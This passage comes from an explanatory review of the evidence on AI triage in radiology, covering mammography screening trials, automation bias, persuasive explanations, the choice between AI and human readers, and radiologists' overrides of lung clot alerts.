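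| Study | Size of low-score group | Cancers in that group | Share of screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 59% of examinations | 20 of 1,679 | 1.2% |
| PRAIM, control group | 53% of examinations | 25 of 1,202 | 2.1% |
| MASAI interim analysis, scores 1–7 | 76% of examinations | 6 of 244 | 2.5% |
| Norwegian simulation | about 70% of human readings | | 2.7% |
| German simulation, main setting | 63% of examinations | set in advance | about 3% |

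In PRAIM and MASAI, this comes to between one and two cancers per 10,000 women screened. The estimates are rough. MASAI's 2.5% is based on only six cancers, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 5.3%. The estimates are also minimum figures, because they include only cancers that radiologists found. In MASAI and in PRAIM's AI group, radiologists could see that the AI had classified these examinations as low-risk and may have looked less carefully.

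Interval cancers are harder for the AI to detect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared two versions of a commercial product. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer one to 93.5%, but each gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Radiologists had missed these cancers too, so leaving low-scoring exams unread wouldn't necessarily lead to more of them, but the AI can't be relied on to catch them.

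MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of the software. A hospital that installs a later version can't assume that the same cut-off score will leave the same share of cancers below it.

The 2025 ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* describes the next large trial, EDITH, which is designed for 660,000 women in the UK. The trial will randomly assign clinic days to standard double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI triage. In the triage group, one person reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones. Because at least one person sees every image, the trial will not settle whether AI results can be accepted without a human reading.

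EDITH allows at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women. AITIC's increase of seven would have exceeded that limit.

### What simulations assume about radiologists

Simulations reuse old readings, so they can miss how radiologists behave when an AI chooses their cases, as PRAIM shows. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net alert, but radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. They also sent 5% of the examinations tagged normal in the AI group to a consensus conference, where several radiologists discuss a suspicious finding.

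Radiologists can improve on the simulated results by correcting the AI's errors, as Leibig and colleagues argue, but they can also reject correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers, and they plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

The objection is much weaker for cases that nobody reads. The AI gives an old mammogram the same score whether or not a radiologist will see the score, so a simulation can count how many known cancers fall below the cut-off. The shares in the table are similar for old records and for screening in practice, which supports using simulations this way.

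For escalated cases, the strength of the objection depends on how much the rule changes the cancer rate among the examinations radiologists read. If AITIC's rule removes about 64% of examinations and very few cancers, the cancer rate among the rest rises from about 6 to about 17 per 1,000. Radiologists might read such a group differently from an ordinary list. A rule that also accepts the most suspicious cases changes the rate less. In the Dutch study, the cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among escalated examinations and 9.8 among accepted ones. Old readings are therefore a better guide to how radiologists would read the cases escalated by that kind of rule.

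Old records can also make the AI look less accurate than it is. If only the AI flags an old mammogram, the woman usually had no further tests at the time, and a cancer that was already there may be missing from the records. A simulation would then count a correct alert as a false alarm. In PRAIM, radiologists could order tests after an alert to find out whether it was right.

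## How clinicians read the cases they are sent

Escalating an error only gives a clinician the chance to correct it. In the opening example, clinicians might leave some of the 36 escalated errors uncorrected and overturn some of the 164 readings that the AI got right.

### A different mix of images

Images that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for doctors too. In the ovarian ultrasound data, Konuk and colleagues found that doctors made more errors as the model's certainty fell. A doctor's average accuracy over all past images will therefore overstate how well they read escalated ones. Doctors still outperformed the model on its least certain cases.

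Disease also becomes more common. A rule like AITIC's, for example, would nearly triple the cancer rate in the radiologist's list.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how much the prevalence of cancer affects how often radiologists miss it. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. The later session also differed from ordinary screening in that no patient's care depended on it.

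On this evidence, radiologists should miss a smaller share of the disease in an escalated list than in an ordinary one. They may also raise more false alarms, because a reader who expects disease needs less evidence to report it. Accepted cases contain very little disease, so a clinician who audits them in a separate batch may miss a larger share of it. Mixing audit cases into the ordinary list should reduce that risk.

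Escalation also removes many of the easy normal images that radiologists could compare with a doubtful one. That might make reading harder, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

A radiologist who knows the escalation rule can also infer the range of the AI's score from the fact that a case was escalated. If the software accepts every case that scores below 1%, any case that reaches a person must have scored at least 1%. Hiding the AI output therefore doesn't make the reading fully independent unless the list also includes randomly chosen cases that the software accepted.

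### Following a wrong output

To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how clinicians would have read the same images without the AI. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) included that comparison in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. They asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest radiographs each, three in each of four modes. The AI was right on two thirds of the images.

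| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four confirmed examples of it | 69% | 27% |

The gap between the columns may exist because the images the AI misread were harder, as Solomon and colleagues acknowledge, though they partly interpret it as automation bias. Physicians who saw no AI output also did much worse on those images. Wrong advice did no measurable harm here, but each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis per mode. The confidence interval for the 24% runs from 10% to 39%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

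In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest radiographs. Accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

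One possible reason for the conflict is that a biased model can be wrong about easy cases, which clinicians would have diagnosed correctly on their own. An escalation rule based on confidence sends clinicians mostly hard cases, where their unaided accuracy is already lower and a wrong AI reading can reduce it less.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a wrong AI output. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, and the study mainly targeted people who were trained to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggested finding was right on 70% of images. Three radiologists rated how factually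 correct each explanation was.

Over all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The most misleading texts contained mostly correct facts. For instance, a text can correctly describe a hazy area in the lung but name the wrong cause. With such texts, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

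Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. A hospital that chooses a display based on its doctors' preferences could therefore pick the riskiest one. The risk is greater for escalated cases because a good rule escalates the cases the AI is more likely to get wrong. In the opening example, the AI was wrong on 18% of escalated cases and 3% of accepted ones.

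Showing both kinds of explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when the explanations were good for correct suggestions and poor for wrong ones. But Kayser and colleagues needed expert ratings to identify those cases. For a new patient, nobody knows whether the quality of the explanation matches that of the advice until a clinician has read the image, which is the same circularity as with heatmap overlap. Explanations also slowed decisions, from an average of 36.0 seconds without one to 43.1 seconds with both.

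### The case for choosing one reader

A hospital can give a case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the third option is rarely the best. They recruited 227 radiologists to read past chest radiographs, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference was the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

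The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their readings on average, even though they moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. Readings improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. This is a problem for escalation, because most rules send the uncertain cases to a radiologist. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved readings.

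Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and wrongly treating its output as independent of what they have seen themselves. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a nodule, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI's output would also triple the odds, but only because of the same shadow, so the correct probability is still 25%. A radiologist who counts the AI as separate evidence triples the odds again to 9 to 9 and arrives at 50%.

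Giving the AI too little weight does less harm. If its output rested on separate evidence, the correct probability would be 50%. A radiologist who multiplied the odds by √3 instead of 3 would arrive at 37%, which is closer to 50% than the unaided 25%. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, underweighting alone only loses part of the AI's benefit, whereas counting the same evidence twice can make an assisted reading worse than an unassisted one.

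They then calculated who should read each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases went to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Many more would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, so training could change who should read each case. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have also urged imaging groups to divide the work between AI and radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*.

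*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyzed 159 radiologists' readings of 324 radiographs from the same experiments and suggests that the gain from choosing case by case is modest. When radiologists' time was counted as free, choosing among the three options brought the stated probabilities about 2.5 percentage points closer to the reference than the best single option did. As the assumed cost of their time rose, the policy eventually used the AI alone.

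Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a related experiment on fact-checking, not medical images. People made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI prediction, although showing the prediction added a negligible benefit.

### Evidence that AI help works

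Other studies have found that radiologists do better with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists who saw the AI's scores found more cancers than radiologists did with double reading, and had the same false positive rate.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 radiologists on 100 brain MRI cases each. They had to predict, from scans taken without contrast dye, whether part of a tumour would light up once dye was injected. With AI support, eight of the 11 became more accurate, and the average time per case fell from 45.6 to 30.6 seconds.

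| Who decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist, shown the AI output | 0.743 |
| AI alone | 0.824 |
| AI, given the radiologist's answer and confidence | 0.841 |

These results contradict the finding that AI support doesn't help, but they don't show that a radiologist with AI does better than the AI alone. The AI gained little from the radiologists' answers, and the confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap almost completely. The radiologists also did poorly at this task on their own, so they had more room to improve than they might on an ordinary chest radiograph.

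*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the best arrangement depends on how capable the AI is, how much its information overlaps with the person's, and how people handle that overlap. A result from one task is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Three ways to hand over a case

A hospital can send a radiologist an escalated image without the AI output. The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues support this for uncertain cases, provided the radiologist gets the clinical history. But the radiologist may overlook something the AI has found. In PRAIM, the safety net recovered cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

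An AI system can also send its output together with its uncertainty. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments saw probabilities rather than a bare "present" or "absent", and their readings still got worse when the AI was uncertain. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose adding reasons. Their language model reads the text of medical reports, not images. When it defers a case, it gives the main reason for the diagnosis, the main reason against it, and a probability. Showing the reason against the diagnosis might counter the persuasive effect that Kayser and colleagues found, but their experiment did not include such a display.

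The remaining option is for the radiologist to record an opinion before seeing the AI's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Committing early can therefore protect a reader from bad advice but also make good advice less useful. Agarwal and colleagues also collected unaided readings before assisted ones in one part of their study, and found no evidence that the order affected quality.

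Having radiologists read escalated cases before they see the AI output is still a sensible default, mainly because the hospital needs to record their readings from both before and after they see it. With enough of these records, the hospital can check whether showing the output helps its own radiologists.

### Overrides on lung scans

Experiments can't show what radiologists do after years with the same product. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied the use of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites of a US health system. A radiologist read every scan. When the software detected a clot, it displayed an alert and moved the scan up the queue. For most radiologists, however, nearly all alerts arrived after they had opened the scan.

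Among 53,880 scans with an AI result, the software flagged about 107 per 1,000. Radiologists rejected 17 of those 107 flags and diagnosed a clot in 16 of the 893 unflagged scans, so they overrode about 16% of positive outputs and 2% of negative ones.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive outputs in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit either explanation. The mortality data don't show which is right. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but 30-day mortality was 4.3% before the software and 5.1% after, a difference of about five standard errors. The later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the software may not be the cause.

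Follow-up scans may help show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The paper's text reports that 1,375 of 35,896 patients had another scan within 30 days, though a figure caption gives 4,095. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both found no clot on 54.2% of the repeat scans. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found no clot on 65.4% and both found one on 30.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only about 48 and 26 patients, respectively.

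A second scan can be clear even if the first diagnosis was right, because patients diagnosed with a clot usually get blood thinners and the clot may have dissolved by then. Even where the radiologist and the AI had agreed on a clot, both reported one again on only 36.1% of repeat scans. Likewise, a clot that appears after the radiologist rejected the AI's flag may be new. Few patients had a second scan, and they are unusual because doctors had a reason to scan them again. To find out who was right, a panel would have to re-read the first scans without knowing what the radiologist or the AI had concluded.

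### Alarms, attention and practice

In the opening example, 18% of the cases clinicians receive contain an AI error. If the hospital lowered its threshold for escalation and sent them 500 cases with 50 errors, that share would fall to 10%. The experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that people miss more of what they rarely see, so clinicians might overlook a larger share of the errors in the larger set. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied how common cancer was, not how often an AI was wrong.

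The lung scan study measured attention more directly, by recording whether radiologists moved the pointer over the key image in an alert. The median radiologist did so for 32% of alerts. The groups that did so least often (8% of alerts on average) and most often (45%) each rejected about 19% of positive outputs, while a group in between (26%) rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least frequent group bypassed the alerts and the most frequent group examined them critically. Pointer movements can't confirm either explanation, and the study didn't test whether false alarms had caused any radiologists to stop looking.

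The effect on skill is even less certain. If a rule accepts 60% of images, a trainee who would have read 10,000 a year reads 4,000, few of them plainly normal. This trainee could plausibly be slower to learn how much normal anatomy varies, but that is conjecture.

The closest measurement comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors still did every examination themselves, so any loss of skill came from working with an aid rather than from seeing fewer cases.

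A radiology department can measure this for its own staff by having each radiologist read, without AI, a set of images that includes ordinary normal ones. It can run this test before it starts accepting AI readings and repeat it each year with new images of similar difficulty.
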